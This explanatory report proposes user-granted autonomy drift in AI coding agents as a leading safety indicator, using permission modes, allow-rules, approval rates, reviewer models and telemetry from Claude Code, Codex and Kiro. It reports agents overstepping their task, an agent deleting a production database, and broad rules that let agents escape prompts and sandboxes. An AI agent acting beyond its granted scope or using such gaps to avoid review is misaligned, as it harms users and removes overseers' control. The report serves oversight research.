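# Drift in user-granted agent autonomy as a safety indicator

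## How users grant autonomy to agents, and what a leading indicator must do

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. This definition follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. User-granted autonomy is how much a user lets an agent do without a person's approval. Users often grant more autonomy over time by approving actions without reading them, turning off approval requests and connecting the agent to more systems. Autonomy drift is the change over time in how much autonomy the same users grant.

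Companies that sell agents can see much of this loosening of user control in their telemetry, the usage records a product collects automatically. If the loosening comes before accidents, an increase in it could serve as a warning, like a growing number of disabled alarms at a chemical plant. Most of the evidence comes from these companies, which profit when people give agents more work.

### From permission prompts to bypass mode

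A fictional developer maintains a company's web application with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming. The settings described here are real. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start with a second AI model checking the agent's actions, but this developer has chosen the older Manual mode. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Each time it stops, it shows a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to approve the action.

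In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command. The user can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, hand the session over to the second model, or refuse. Commands that only read, such as listing a directory, mostly run without a prompt. In her first weeks, the developer reads every prompt and occasionally refuses a command, typing a note about what to do instead.

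By the second month she has approved the test suite so many times that she chooses to stop the prompts. Claude Code saves an allow-rule, a standing permission that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. A rule for a shell command applies to every later session in the same code repository, whereas permission to edit files expires with the session. Small differences in wording can change how much a rule allows. A rule for "git log" followed by anything lets her agent view the project's history, while a rule for "git" followed by anything also lets it discard or publish work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command that began with "python". In practice this permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete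 files or send data.

In the fourth month, the developer wants to run a long job overnight, so she starts Claude Code in bypass mode. This setting lets the agent act without permission prompts. The first time she uses it, she sees a warning and has to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Later sessions skip the warning, so turning on the mode no longer takes any thought. A few safeguards remain in this mode. Rules that forbid an action still block it, and an attempt to delete her whole home directory still triggers a prompt or a refusal.

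How dangerous this is depends on the sandbox, which technically limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI describes Codex as having two separate layers, a sandbox mode that determines what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. Anthropic makes the same distinction and advises users to keep bypass mode for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. A bad command there destroys the contents of the container, while on the developer's own laptop it can destroy anything she could destroy herself. Products also combine the layers differently. OpenAI's "full access" removes both the sandbox and the prompts, while Claude Code's bypass mode removes the prompts and leaves the sandbox as a separate choice. A count of sessions in bypass mode therefore means different things in different products, and means little unless the sandbox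 setting is also recorded.

In the sixth month she connects the agent to the team's issue tracker, her work email and the company's cloud account. She has not changed the permission mode, but the agent can now send messages in her name and alter data stored outside her laptop. A single allow-rule can cover every tool that a connected service offers, including tools the service adds later.

She could instead have used automated review, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks whether an action may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's own rules apply first, reads and most edits in the working directory go through, and the reviewing model judges most other actions. By default it blocks actions such as production deployments and mass deletion in cloud storage. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user. It also suspends the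 broadest allow-rules while auto mode is on, so a user who switches from Manual mode with a rule allowing all shell commands ends up with more checks than before.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of OpenAI's version. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewing model refused seven of them. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught about 90% of the cases where an agent overstepped its task, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

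### Looser permissions, less careful review, wider access

The word "drift" can cover three changes in this developer's half-year, and an indicator that mixes them will mislead.

She loosened her permissions by adding allow-rules and switching to bypass mode. These changes are the easiest to record because each is a dated edit to a setting.

By the time she saved the rule for the test suite, she had long since stopped reading the prompt, although she still answered it every time. A settings file would not show this lapse in review, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls by its common name, approval fatigue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and observe that one request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. They liken the result to browser security warnings,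 which users clicked past more than 90% of the time.

Connecting the accounts widened the agent's access. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development. Even a user who had approved few actions in advance could have suffered the same loss by carelessly approving one.

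Looser permissions and wider access are both forms of autonomy drift, because the user grants them. Careless review is a loss of oversight under unchanged settings. These three changes can occur separately. For example, a developer who turns on bypass mode inside a sealed container loosens the agent's permissions but may well narrow its access.

Users can also substitute one way of granting autonomy for another. Trębacz and colleagues report that people frustrated by prompts switch to full access, write allow-rules that are too broad, or approve commands without fully understanding them. An employer who forbids bypass mode prevents only the most visible of these responses. The telemetry might then show less drift even as users understand less of what they approve.

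Permissions are also easier to loosen than to tighten. Claude Code lets users view and delete their allow-rules, but Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way of narrowing permissions once a task no longer needs them. Some of the rise in any count of allow-rules will therefore come from old rules being kept, including rules that nobody has used for months.

### Oversight and the oversight gap

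These changes matter for safety only if they reduce oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most exact definitions for judging when that happens. The paper is about AI companies that automate their own research, but its definitions also apply to anyone who uses an agent. A person has oversight of a process to the extent that she understands it and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs she wants, for instance by checking an agent's work for errors.

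Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight achieved is how much the work gets. The oversight gap is the difference:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve oversight, which comes from expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. It isn't used to calculate the gap between the oversight the work needs and the oversight achieved, because people can leave capacity unused, whether to save money or through negligence. Oversight erosion is a widening of that gap.

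The developer's gap can widen even if she works just as attentively. Demand for oversight rises when she connects the cloud account, because a mistake can now do more damage, and when the agent produces more code per hour than she can read. Her capacity may also shrink if she writes less code herself and no longer knows it well enough to find errors. Other factors narrow the gap. A better model may make fewer mistakes, agents leave detailed logs, and she could use the hours she saves for checking. Chan and colleagues track changes in demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety.

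One of their fourteen proposed metrics, a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, is very close to this indicator. They rate it among the easiest starting points for a company and count it as evidence about the extent of automation and about oversight demand, but not about oversight achieved. They say the gap is tracked directly by the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, sorted by how much review the work received. That metric takes the most effort, and it tends to arrive late because the worst defects surface only after the work is in use.

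Anthropic holds that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Its usage study found that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some of them had changed how they supervised. Anthropic's point is fair, but being in a position to intervene is closer to what Chan and colleagues call capacity, and a developer who could stop her agent at any moment may not be watching it.

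### Why work moves towards the limit of safe operation

Safety managers in industry distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm after it happens, from leading indicators, which change early enough for managers to act before harm occurs. For example, the number of injuries that keep workers at home is a lagging indicator, and the share of pressure valves that fail inspection is a leading one.

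The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that the need for the second sort depends on the hazard. Where accidents are small and frequent, as in ordinary workplaces, a count of lost-time injuries measures safety directly. For ferries or aircraft, managers watch the defences against particular kinds of accident. For nuclear plants, engineers cannot wait for enough meltdowns to compute a rate, so they model how an accident could unfold and verify each protective system separately during operation. Agents produce harms across much of this range. Broken builds are common enough to count, but a wiped production database or a leaked set of customer records is rare for any one company, so a record of weakening defences may be the only evidence available beforehand.

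Rasmussen also explained why defences weaken. He pictured work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of functionally acceptable performance. People vary how they do their jobs, in small ways that he compared to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But workers also find the ways that take the least effort, and managers push for efficiency. These pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and are likely to move it steadily towards the third. If someone crosses that boundary and cannot go back, an accident may follow.

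Backup defences hide the movement, because breaking one rule has no visible effect while the other layers of protection hold. How close one person is to the limit then depends on which rules other people have broken. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each made choices that saved time or money, and none of them could see the whole system.

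The situation with agents is very similar. Answering permission prompts takes effort, deadlines add pressure, and an allow-rule that removes the prompts usually does no immediate harm. A developer may skim the agent's commands because a colleague will review the finished code, while the colleague skims the code, assuming the developer watched the agent write it.

Rasmussen's account has weaknesses as evidence. He drew it largely from investigations of disasters, where drift is easy to see afterwards, and organisations that drift for years without an accident are not investigated. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later simulation study, reproduced the migration he described, but because it was built on his assumptions, it can show only that they produce drift, not how often real workplaces drift.

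This account also implies a limit on any usage measure. Telemetry records how users move but not how far they are from the boundary, and the danger depends on that distance. A more reliable model or a good sandbox can push the boundary outward faster than the user approaches it. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to make boundaries visible to the people near them, because workers tend to use up any extra safety margin and safety campaigns work only while the pressure lasts. He also warned that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," which applies to every indicator.

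### The causal chain and the three tests

An indicator based on autonomy drift assumes a chain of causes: permissions loosen, people catch fewer of the agent's errors, and harm rises. A simple product shows where the chain can break:

expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors missed × loss per missed error

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week and 1% of them are harmful errors (the numbers are invented). If the user catches eight of the ten errors, two get through. If she switches to bypass mode and catches only five, five get through. If a new model arrives in the same month and halves the error rate, an average of 2.5 get through, only slightly more than at the start. If she had been approving prompts without reading them, she might have been catching no errors, and switching to bypass mode would not have let any more through. Wider access can raise total harm even if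 the number of uncaught errors stays the same, because each one can do more damage.

Three tests follow for any proposed measure, and they apply to everything from a count of allow-rules to a regulator's survey.

The measure should rise only when the gap widens between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. It should not change when people merely supervise in a different way, or when they let a competent automated reviewer handle approval prompts they were never reading. If it does change in these cases, it is recording changes in habits rather than a loss of oversight.

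A leading indicator must change before harm occurs. Drift and accidents could both rise because people use agents more, and users might tighten their settings after an accident, so that the largest change in the data would come after the event. Drift must therefore precede accidents among the same users or teams, at comparable levels of use.

A leading indicator must leave enough time to act, and how much is enough depends on who is acting. Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its own servers. An employer has to notice the change, agree on a policy and roll it out. Rasmussen estimated that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules. A warning that arrives three weeks before the harm could help the company that makes the agent but be too late for a legislature.

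## Which signals can be recorded, and what published data show

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the product checks the action against its rules and may prompt the user for approval. The product then runs or blocks the action and returns the result to the model. The product can log each step, and any measure of autonomy drift has to start from these log entries.

Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, a manual for companies that want to export records of their employees' Claude Code sessions, describes detailed log entries. For each action, Claude Code logs whether it was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision. The log has separate values for approving once, approving and stopping further prompts, refusing, and dismissing the prompt without answering. Other entries record changes of permission mode, time spent waiting for the user, and connections to outside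 services.

### Eight signals

The table defines eight signals. The product's maker can record all of them, and the table shows who else can see each one. A turn is one stretch of agent work, from a user's message until the agent stops. "Model provider" here means a company that sees only the requests other companies' products send to its model.

| Signal | Definition | Employer | Model provider | Outside researcher |
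|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode at session start | Interactive sessions that begin in a given mode ÷ all interactive sessions, with the sandbox setting noted | Codex: yes. Claude Code: later changes of mode only | No | No |
| Allow-rules | Number: standing permissions in force per active user. Breadth: share of users with a rule that permits arbitrary code | New rules saved from a prompt; others only by reading settings files | No | Only settings files in public code repositories |
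| Prompt share | Actions that trigger a permission prompt ÷ all actions attempted | Yes | No | No |
| Approval rate | Prompts approved ÷ all prompts shown | Yes | No | No |
| Decision time | Seconds between the prompt and the user's answer | Claude Code: yes, with optional tracing | No | No |
| Interruptions | Turns the user stops before the agent has finished ÷ all turns | Hard to separate from other user input | No | No |
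| Time without a human turn | Time from when the agent starts work until it next stops | Estimate from activity records | No | No |
| Connected tools and credentials | Services connected per user, split into read-only and able to make changes, with the powers of each credential | Connections, but not the powers of the credentials | Tools offered to the model in each request | Downloads of public tools |

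The approval rate can fall when a user gives an agent more autonomy. In an invented example, the developer's agent attempts 200 actions in a week, 40 of them trigger prompts, and she approves 38. Her prompt share is 20% and her approval rate is 95%. She then saves an allow-rule for the test suite, which accounted for 25 of the prompts, all approved. The next week she sees 15 prompts and approves 13, so her prompt share falls to 7.5% and her approval rate to 87%. She looks more careful even though she has loosened her permissions, because the rule removed prompts she always approved. If she switches to bypass mode, she is no longer counted in the approval rate.

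Counting allow-rules can also mislead, because fifty narrow rules can permit less than one rule that allows any Python script. A usable test of a rule's breadth is whether Claude Code suspends it in auto mode. Anthropic says this applies to rules that allow any shell command, any script for an interpreter such as Python or Node, or anything a package manager can run. It concedes that such a list will always be incomplete. Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file at OpenAI with a standing permission to launch a second copy of Codex with no approvals and no sandbox, which a program that looked only for interpreter names would have missed.

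Decision time includes the whole period the agent waits for an answer, so a ten-minute delay could mean that the user was reading carefully or was away. But a user who approves a forty-line script in two seconds can't have read it. Counting the approvals that came too fast for the length of the command is therefore more useful than averaging the waiting times.

Credentials are the hardest to record. Claude Code's log records that a service connected and, if the employer turns on detailed logging, which service. It doesn't record whether the access token lets the agent read one project or administer the whole cloud account. An employer has to look that up in the service's access settings.

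### Who can see the signals

The product's maker can observe the most because its software displays the permission prompts and stores the rules. The maker is often also the model provider, as with Claude Code and Codex, but not always. According to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), Amazon's coding agent Kiro currently uses an Anthropic model for automated review. Amazon can count how often Kiro's users refuse a prompt, but Anthropic would not see this in the requests sent to its model.

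A provider has a poor view of agents built by its customers because it receives each step as a separate request. The customer's program sends a request containing the conversation so far, and the model replies with a proposed action. The program carries out the action, perhaps after asking a person, and sends the result in a new request. Between the two requests, a hundred others may have arrived from the same customer's account, on behalf of other users or of other agents working for the same user.

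Anthropic states that it has no reliable way to group independent requests into sessions. It therefore cannot follow an agent's run from start to finish, or tell how experienced the person using it is. Matching the text of successive requests would link only some of them, because programs often shorten or rewrite a long conversation before sending it again, and an agent can hand part of its task to a second agent that starts with a fresh conversation. Even correctly matched requests would not include the approval, which happens inside the customer's program. Nor can the approval be inferred from timing, since a thirty-second gap between requests might be a person reading the command or a test suite running.

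Anthropic worked around this by examining actions one at a time. It took a random sample of 998,481 actions from its public API, which customers' programs use to reach the model, and had Claude judge each one from its context. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. In manual checks, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Claude could also miss involvement, since a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. These figures roughly describe API traffic as a whole, but they cannot show whether any user has loosened control.

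Employers can see much more, but with some gaps. In Claude Code's export, a single value, "config", covers almost every decision made without asking the user, whether the reason was an allow-rule, company policy, bypass mode, a permission given earlier in the session, or that the action was harmless. An employer can therefore see prompts becoming rarer but can't tell why. Claude Code also logs each change of permission mode, but a developer who starts every session in bypass mode makes no change to log. Codex is better in this respect because its log entry for the start of each conversation includes the sandbox and approval settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

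Neither product exports these logs unless someone turns the export on. Claude Code users can also disable parts of the export if their administrator hasn't locked the setting, and those who do may be the ones who loosen their controls most. Software updates can also change the recorded counts. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a prompt that failed for technical reasons as a refusal by the user. It now logs the failure as "config", so an upgrade can reduce the apparent number of refusals even if users' behavior hasn't changed.

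*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's security staff use such logs to investigate alerts. The company also tracks which tools employees connect and how often the sandbox blocks an action or prompts the user. This is close to the data an indicator would need, but the article gives no rates.

Which signals can be recorded also depends on the product. GitKraken, which sells software to developers, scores each team member's autonomy from the number of actions in their agent sessions. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* leaves out the coding tool Cursor because Cursor's interface does not supply session-level actions in a form GitKraken can score. The company presents a low score as a sign that a team is getting too little value from its tools, and advises managers to pair low scorers with heavy users. This advice encourages an increase in autonomy that a safety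 team reading the same logs might take as a warning.

Outside researchers see almost none of this unless a company shares its records. Jellyfish, which sells analytics to engineering departments, could publish *AI Agent Autonomy* because its customers export their Claude Code logs to it. Researchers without such access can inspect how an agent is built. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI that is unrelated to Anthropic's similarly named study, proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code, the program that runs the model and connects it to tools. This avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. But the score measures how much autonomy the design allows, so it would stay the same even if every user switched off the approval prompts.

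### What the permission figures show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, which all sell agents, published the main figures on permissions. Anthropic published its first set in February 2026, covering late 2025 and early 2026. Its second set, mostly from June, is in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing manual approval with automated review. Amazon published its figures in November, when it launched a similar feature. Anthropic and Amazon therefore had a reason to publish numbers that make permission prompts look ineffective.

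| Product and date | Figure | What it counts | Change or snapshot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February 2026 | About 20%, rising to over 40% | Interactive sessions with full auto-approve, for users with under 50 sessions and at 750 sessions | Change with experience | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | 5%, rising to about 9% | Turns interrupted, for users with around 10 sessions and for experienced users | Change with experience | Anthropic |
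| Claude Code, October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45, then lower | 99.9th-percentile turn length, all interactive sessions | Change over time | Anthropic |
| Claude Code inside Anthropic, August to December 2025 | 5.4, falling to 3.3 | Human interventions per session | Change over time | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | 49.5%, growing about 5 points every 5 weeks | Active command-line users who had written a shell allow-rule | Change over time | Anthropic |
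| Claude Code, June 2026 | 62% | Users who had ever used bypass mode or stopped further prompts for a shell command | Snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | Snapshot | Anthropic |
| Codex inside OpenAI, April 2026 | "A sizable minority" | Users who allowed every command beginning with "python" | Snapshot | Trębacz and colleagues |
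| Kiro, one week, published November 2026 | 15.8% | Actions preceded by a prompt, interactive command-line sessions | Snapshot | Giri and Raina |
| Kiro, same week | 97.1% | Prompts approved | Snapshot | Giri and Raina |
| Kiro, same week | 13.4% | Sessions started with all tools trusted, Kiro's bypass mode | Snapshot | Giri and Raina |

The first row comes closest to measuring autonomy drift, since it shows how behaviour differs with experience. Under full auto-approve, the agent runs without manual approval. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. The upper end of the curve therefore describes very heavy users, who may have granted more autonomy from the beginning. To demonstrate drift, Anthropic would have to compare those users' later sessions with their first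 ones. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

The allow-rule figure is the only permission measure in the table with a published rate of change over calendar time. It is rising fast, by about one percentage point a week, but it includes people who no longer use their old rules. The 62% figure, for users who had ever used bypass mode or stopped further prompts for a shell command, is even less able to fall, because users stay in the total however cautious they later become. A measure meant to detect a return to tighter control would need to count the rules that users added, deleted and used each month.

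Anthropic also describes the breadth of these rules ambiguously. The company reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell rule, that "5% allow any shell command outright", and that another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow practically the same thing. If both percentages refer to all active users, 48% of users had a rule with almost no limits, and nearly every rule-writer had one. If they refer only to the rule-writers, the figure is about 24% of users. Both results are high, but one is twice the other, so a company publishing such a number should state which users the percentage refers to.

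The share of sessions that start in bypass mode has fewer of these problems, because each session counts once and the share falls when a user returns to manual approval. But Anthropic reported this share, 25%, for only one date. It lies between the 20% and 40% reported in February, but those earlier figures used a different definition and separated users by experience, so comparing the figures does not show whether bypass mode became more or less common in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also does not report how many of these sessions ran in isolated containers, where it recommends bypass mode. The June figures do at least predate August, when automated review became the default.

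Users approve nearly all the prompts they see. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in its earlier account of how it built auto mode and 97% in August 2026, close to Kiro's 97.1%. The implied drop in refusals, from 7% to 3%, is weak evidence of a trend because Anthropic gives neither the sample nor the period for either figure, and prompts, users and models all changed in the meantime. A high approval rate also does not prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and should be approved. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

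By Kiro's figures, out of 1,000 actions, Kiro asked for approval of 158, and users approved about 153 and refused fewer than five. The 158 seems to be an average over all interactive command-line sessions, including those that started with all tools trusted. If the sessions with all tools trusted were of ordinary length and triggered no prompts, Kiro asked for approval of roughly 18% of actions in the other sessions. The share of actions that trigger a prompt can therefore fall because more people have turned prompts off, even if the remaining users see as many as before.

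Automated review reduces the prompt share much further. In a one-week sample from Amazon's internal trial, Kiro's rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewing model checked the other 30%. The model referred about 2% of those to the user, or around 0.6% of all actions. The share in the other sample was 15.8%, although the two samples cover different people. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often under automated review than in manual mode. A steep fall in prompts may mean that a second model has taken over the checking, so anyone tracking the prompt share has to separate sessions by permission mode first.

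Comparisons between products are even less reliable because products ask for approval under different conditions. Codex asks when an action would leave its sandbox, while Kiro asks before many actions that its rules don't already allow. In the OpenAI example described earlier, 7.2% of actions would have interrupted a person in manual mode, less than half of Kiro's share, but this difference could exist even if both products had identical users.

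### How long agents run and how often people step in

The near-doubling in turn length that Anthropic reports applies to the longest one in a thousand turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th remained fairly stable. Anthropic had good reasons to look at the longest turns, since new users with short tasks can hide a change among ambitious users. But the 99.9th percentile is also sensitive to who is using the product. It fell after mid-January 2026, when the user base was doubling and people were returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic suggests both as causes.

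Anthropic also noted that the earlier rise was smooth across model releases, and took this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks had contributed, because better models alone should have produced sudden jumps. Jellyfish found such a jump in its customers' data from spring 2026. The 99.9th-percentile turn length stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With Opus 4.7, it spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. The two companies studied different months and customers, so Jellyfish's finding doesn't refute Anthropic's interpretation, but it makes it harder to treat long runs as a measure of trust.

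Combining the two datasets into one trend from 45 minutes to 90 would be a mistake because the companies measure duration differently. Anthropic stops timing when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or responds to an interruption. Jellyfish reconstructs turns from minute-by-minute activity records, and its figure includes idle gaps. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that had waited over three hours for an automated build to finish, and another that resumed every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. Because long runs can be mostly waiting, an indicator should measure what the agent did during the run as well as how long it lasted.

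Jellyfish also measured supervision, defined as the share of a turn during which a person was active. The person was active for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary short ones. Much of this difference follows from the definitions, because a turn becomes long by continuing without human input. A developer who watched the screen throughout without typing would also be counted as inactive.

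Among Claude Code's users, interruptions per turn rose with experience, while inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell by more than a third in four months. These figures seem to conflict partly because one compares users by experience and the other compares months, but they probably also count different things. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about four turns in a typical session. At that length, interrupting 9% of turns comes to 0.36 interruptions per session, about a ninth of the 3.3 interventions recorded internally. Either Anthropic's staff have far longer sessions, or "interventions" includes more than stopping the agent in the middle of a turn.

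Even a precise count would need interpretation. Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months in which they intervened less, so they may have had less to correct. Also, only some interruptions show a person catching an error. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

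Counting the actions an agent takes per user message avoids the problem of waiting time. Anthropic measured this in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The average was around ten, with about five when the user appeared to be a novice at the task and twelve when the user appeared to be an expert, as judged by Claude from the transcript. The pattern remained after Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. The link with expertise is a reason not to treat long chains of unsupervised actions as a sign of poor oversight. Anthropic reports this measure for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether chains grew longer. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

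All of these measures cover one agent at a time. A user who starts three agents instead of one may show the same turn length, approval rate and number of actions per message while having three times as much to watch. Vaughan (2026) summarises OpenAI's data on Codex for the week ending 11 June 2026, when 63.9% of individual users ran no agents in parallel. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to a single agent, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. Staff at the 99th percentile accumulated 71 hours of agent runtime a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, which is more than anyone can watch as it happens. These numbers are a snapshot, and OpenAI's staff are not typical users, but the number of agents running at once should be recorded alongside the eight signals in the table.

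### Connected tools and agents outside coding

None of the figures above shows what agents can reach. The largest public source on that is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It covers tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Developers package these tools into small programs called MCP servers, and many publish them for anyone to download.

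Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery. After removing duplicates and unpopular entries, he used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or act by changing something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from the two main registries for JavaScript and Python software.

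Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a web browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the increase. General-purpose tools of this kind, usable in open environments such as the web, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, though experts agreed with the model less often on which tools belonged in that group.

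The direction of this trend is more reliable than its size. Stein's data start in the month MCP was released, when very few people used it. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. A download records an installation, which may be an automatic step in setting up a new machine, and Stein counts each one as a single use of every tool on the server. If a server has twenty tools that act and five that read, each download adds twenty uses to the first group and five to the second, even if the user only reads with it. The data exclude connectors built into chat products.

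Download counts also don't identify who is downloading, so the trend would look the same whether existing users had widened their agents' access or new users had arrived with different needs. An agent with an email tool might still ask before sending every message. Stein's data therefore show a rise in what agents are equipped to do. This is some evidence of growing oversight demand, but it provides no evidence about the oversight achieved.

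The method works better for narrow tools with an obvious purpose. Stein counted 47 public servers able to make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator could use this kind of early information to decide where to look more closely. A browser tool is much less informative because an agent can use it to read the news or to empty a bank account. As general-purpose tools replace narrow ones, it will be harder to tell what agents are doing from the list of installed tools, and Stein expects the method to stop working if agents begin building their own tools as needed.

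Stein suggests tracking skills instead, packaged workflows that tell an agent how to use its tools for a particular job. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who used skills rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% by 11 June 2026. That figure counts a skill for formatting reports the same as one for deploying software, so it measures only adoption until someone sorts the skills by what they can change.

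The work people give to coding agents is also moving closer to live systems. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, the share spent deploying, configuring, monitoring or otherwise operating software grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent writing documents and analysing data roughly doubled to about 20%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports a similar spread beyond programmers, with the number of non-developers using Codex up 137-fold on individual plans and 189-fold on organisational plans since August 2025.

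All the permission figures above come from coding tools, and they may not carry over to other work. Programmers can run tests and compare versions before they release anything, which makes it reasonable to let an agent proceed and check the result. An email to a customer, by contrast, cannot be tested before it is sent or taken back afterwards. Anthropic warns that the move from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

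Anthropic documents the same permission-decision entries for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, as for Claude Code. Niemi, writing for the data-search company Elastic, notes that administrators configure Cowork's export centrally. He adds that the export includes full details automatically, whereas Claude Code hides the text of prompts and commands by default. An employer could therefore calculate approval rates for people who send messages and edit shared documents through an agent, and see what each approval was for.

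## Separating drift from growth, new defaults and better models

A company's overall rate of auto-approval can stay flat while all its users loosen control, if enough cautious newcomers join. Anthropic cites rapid growth as a reason the typical Claude Code turn stayed about the same length in late 2025. Autonomy drift means change among the same users, so an indicator has to remove the effect of changes in who uses the product.

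### Splitting a change into behaviour and user mix

An analyst can sort users into groups, such as new and experienced, and divide the change in the overall rate into two parts:

change in overall rate = sum of (average group share × change in group rate) + sum of (average group rate × change in group share)

"Average" here means the midpoint between the starting and later values. The first sum is the effect of changed behaviour within the groups, and the second is the effect of a changed mix of users. Together they equal the whole change. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition.

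The numbers in this example are invented:

| Group | Share of users, start | Share of users, later | Auto-approve rate, start | Auto-approve rate, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 75% | 20% | 24% |
| Experienced | 50% | 25% | 40% | 46% |
| All users | 100% | 100% | 30% | 29.5% |

Changes in behaviour within the groups add 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 6 = 4.75 points. The change in the mix of users adds 22 × 0.25 = 5.5 points for new users and removes 43 × 0.25 = 10.75 points for experienced ones, a net loss of 5.25 points. The overall rate therefore falls by half a point, even though both groups loosened their control.

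This example counts each user once. If the rate is instead a share of sessions, the group shares must also be shares of sessions, and a few people who run the agent all day can dominate the result. Counting sessions is reasonable for estimating total exposure to harm, but a measure of how people change should average each user's own rate.

### Following the same users

The decomposition can also miss drift, because new users become experienced ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product has 80 new users who auto-approve 20% of their sessions and 20 experienced users who auto-approve 40%, which makes 24% overall. Six months later, nobody has joined or left, but 50 of the new users have become experienced and now auto-approve 40%, so the overall rate is 34%. The rate within each group is unchanged, so the formula attributes the whole ten-point rise to user mix, even though 50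 people have doubled the share of sessions they auto-approve.

The remedy is to group people by something that cannot change, such as the month they signed up (their sign-up cohort). Changes within a cohort then show how existing users' behavior is changing. A new cohort has no earlier rate for comparison, so the analyst should report its starting rate separately. If each new cohort starts out granting more autonomy than the last, perhaps because online tutorials recommend bypass mode, the product's users as a whole become less cautious even if no individual has drifted.

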